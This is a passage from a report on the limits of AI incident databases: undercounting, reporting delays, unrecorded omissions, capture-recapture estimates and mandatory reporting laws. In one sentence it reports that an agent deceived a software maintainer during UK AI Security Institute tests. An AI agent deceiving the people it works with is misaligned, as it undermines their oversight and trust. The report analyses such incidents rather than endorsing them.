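Their example shows how uncertain the harm count can be. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. For 2024 they found two incidents with two cases of harm. For 2025 they found 12 incidents, with an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. Six of the 12 concerned individuals and three concerned safety tests, so nearly all the estimated cases must come from the other three, which were broad accounts rather than single events. One of these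 drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A single disclosure can therefore add more cases to the count than all the incidents about individuals, and the recorded increase would have been far smaller if OpenAI had not made its statement.

### Causes that stay inside companies

The people best placed to explain a failure usually work for the company that made or used the system, and they have good reasons to keep quiet. McGregor explains that a written account of how an AI system caused harm can become evidence in a lawsuit, because a court can order the company to hand it over. In March 2026, a US jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and plaintiffs in about 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting for the outcome. Many companies collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without describing anything as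 harm.

The AI Incident Database tried to obtain the missing explanations by recording official responses from developers, as cybersecurity databases do. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which analysed all 962 incidents then in the database, found very few such responses. In a study by Allmendinger and colleagues, companies had themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

Internal data can change a diagnosis, as the car's recorded data did for the fatal Uber crash. It can also show how often nothing went wrong. During the UK AI Security Institute's tests, an agent deceived a software maintainer. A newspaper might have learned of that, but not of the 112 runs in which agents stayed within bounds.

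Companies also hold the records of near misses, such as a wrong payment that an employee stopped. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) argues that these records are needed to separate the probability that a system makes an error from the probability that the error causes harm. Suppose a bank's system makes 1,000 wrong payments a year and employees stop 990. The public can learn of at most ten. If the bank then dismisses half of the employees and 100 wrong payments get through, the public record shows ten times as many failures, although the system makes no more errors than before.

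### Delay

Incidents can take years to enter a database. Police in Maryland wrongly arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, allegedly relying on a face-recognition lead. The AI Incident Database added her case about five years later, in mid-2026. The same batch includes a patient's May 2023 stroke, to which an AI-enabled surgical navigation system allegedly contributed, and the August 2024 arrest of Robert Dillon.

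Such delays distort trends. Suppose 100 incidents happen every year, and the database adds half of them in the same year, a quarter in the next and a quarter in the year after that. At the end of the third year, it holds 100 incidents from the first year, 75 from the second and 50 from the third. The annual number of incidents appears to have halved, although it has stayed the same. An analyst can reduce this error by allowing the same reporting time for each year, for example by counting only incidents added within 12 months of happening.

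The AI Incident Database has a page that shows the time between each incident and its first published report. It leaves out the further delay between that report and the database entry. The page also cannot include incidents that nobody has reported yet, so delays for recent years look shorter than they will once those incidents are reported.

Gaps between news reports on the same case can also inflate the count in the OECD monitor. If a newspaper covers a wrongful arrest in March and the lawsuit in October, the monitor may count the second article as a new incident. A case that stays in the news for years could therefore be counted several times.

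### Do incident records overlook omissions?

Ackoff complained that company accounts record errors of commission but not of omission. The incidents from mid-2026 allow a rough test of whether the same applies to AI. Of the 122 titles from Incident 1471 to Incident 1592, only about three mainly describe something a system or its makers failed to do. Google's earthquake alert system reportedly underestimated the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey and did not send urgent warnings to millions of people. OpenAI allegedly failed to intervene in conversations that preceded a user's suicide. A name-reading system at an Arizona college reportedly skipped some graduates and misannounced others.

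The count only partly supports Ackoff. Titles describe results, not causes, so a wrong action may result from an omission in the design. Much of the batch is also deliberate misuse, which nearly always involves an action. But in all three exceptions, people could tell what should have happened. Seismologists measured the earthquake, and the graduates were in the hall waiting for their names.

When a hiring tool never shows a qualified applicant to an employer, the applicant has no such evidence. The applicant hears nothing, like everyone else who was turned down, and the employer does not know the applicant exists. Incident 1575 concerns hiring, but it records an allegation that Eightfold's tools secretly scored applicants, which is an action. It does not identify anyone who should have got an interview.

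Whether a failure has identifiable victims may therefore matter more than whether it is an omission.

| | A clear event with identifiable victims | Harm spread over many people |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Wrongful arrest: often recorded | Credit scores that penalise a postcode: rarely recorded |
| Omission | Missing earthquake warning: recorded | Qualified applicants never shown: rarely recorded |

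Omissions probably fall into the right-hand column more often, which would explain why Ackoff's rule works reasonably well without being exact.

Modern company reports show a similar pattern. Companies listed in the United States must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, about any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the filings the companies involved had made before and after. Language models did most of the coding and agreed closely with a human coder. For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk either before or afterwards. The filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or the concentration of power.

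A company's annual reports can also leave out a clear error of commission. In December 2018, an automated machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon's annual reports before and after the accident named no harm from AI. These filings cover risks to the company, so they include harm to other people only if it might cost the company money.

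In the essay that The Systems Thinker republished, Ackoff advised organisations to record every important decision, including decisions not to act. The record would state the expected effects, the assumptions, the information used and who decided, and somebody would later compare it with what happened. This method suits AI systems well. A hiring tool could log every applicant it rejects, and the employer could have recruiters review a random sample. If they examine 500 of 10,000 rejected applications and find 15 qualified people, the employer can estimate that the tool rejected about 300 qualified people, a figure that news reports could not have supplied.

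### Estimating the incidents that nobody recorded

The overlap between two databases gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count fish in a lake. Suppose one database holds 400 incidents and another holds 300, and 60 appear in both. The first database has found 60 of the second one's 300, or 20%. If it has found 20% of all incidents too, its 400 entries imply a total of 2,000:

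estimated total = 400 × 300 / 60 = 2,000

The two databases together hold 640 different incidents, so about 1,360 are missing from both.

The formula assumes that an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. Databases compiled from the same newspapers violate this assumption. Suppose 10,000 incidents happened, newspapers covered 2,000 of them, and each database contains a random sample of those 2,000. The expected overlap is again 60, and the formula again gives 2,000, which is the correct number of incidents covered by newspapers but omits the other 8,000.

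Famous cases lower the estimate further. Suppose 500 of the 2,000 covered incidents were prominent and 1,500 were minor.

| | Prominent | Minor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered by the press | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| In the first database | 250 | 150 | 400 |
| In the second database | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| Expected in both | 100 | 10 | 110 |

With 110 shared incidents, the formula gives only 1,091. Applying it separately to prominent and minor incidents gives 500 and 1,500, which are the correct totals for incidents that reached the press. Refinements like this cannot account for incidents that neither database had any chance of finding.

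Other mistakes raise the estimate. If the databases share 60 incidents but the analyst recognises only 40 because the titles and dates differ, the estimate is 3,000. Duplicate entries in the OECD monitor would also raise it. These errors could partly cancel the effect of shared newspapers, but this isn't reliable. A source that does not depend on the press would help more. The OECD plans to accept submissions from the public and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, some of which will cover incidents that no journalist reported.

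### What the law requires companies to report

Mandatory reports could avoid some of these distortions because they don't depend on a journalist's interest. They already exist in other fields, and McGregor mentions US agencies that collect data on aviation accidents, the side effects of medicines and dangerous consumer products. For automated vehicles and driver assistance, NHTSA requires crash reports under its Standing General Order, though calculating a crash rate also requires the mileage. Mengesha and colleagues count vehicle crash filings among the strongest kinds of evidence because an analyst can read the number directly from an official source.

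Rules for AI in general are much narrower.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Does the public see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | No requirement to publish |
| California's SB 53 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No requirement to publish |
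| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A few developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | No requirement to publish |
| US securities law | Companies registered with the SEC | Risks that matter to investors | Yes |

Under the EU law, reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities, while reports on general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues object that nobody is required to combine the two sets of reports, and that the definition of a serious incident excludes many harms that most people would consider serious. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had delayed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

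The Californian law would cover almost none of the cases in the table of 28 causes. Amazon's hiring tool, the traffic camera in China and the robots at the Henn-na Hotel were not advanced general-purpose models, and none caused a catastrophe. The law may produce good records of rare and extreme events, but it will not help to estimate how often ordinary systems fail.

There is some evidence that making failures public reduces them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study in which injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also cite a warning from cybersecurity, where SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to disclose cyber risks whether or not they were particularly exposed, and the disclosures became less closely linked to later breaches. AI disclosures may be following the same pattern, since the share of large US companies that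 name AI as a material risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. After Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, Google's parent company, Alphabet, repeated its general list of AI risks in its next annual report and added only "violation of rights of publicity".

Several proposals aim to make incident reports more detailed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining mandatory and voluntary reporting. Aviation already has a confidential system for reporting near misses. McGregor would have governments begin with security incidents, because they have long collected data on software vulnerabilities and companies resist such collection less. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define terms such as "vulnerability", "hazard" and "adverse event" and prepare for federal reporting, starting with voluntary measures.

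An employer cannot report an omission it does not know about, so neither a legal duty to report nor a promise of confidentiality would add wrongly rejected applicants to the record. The law would also have to require employers to look for these errors, for example by auditing a random sample of the applicants their tools rejected.
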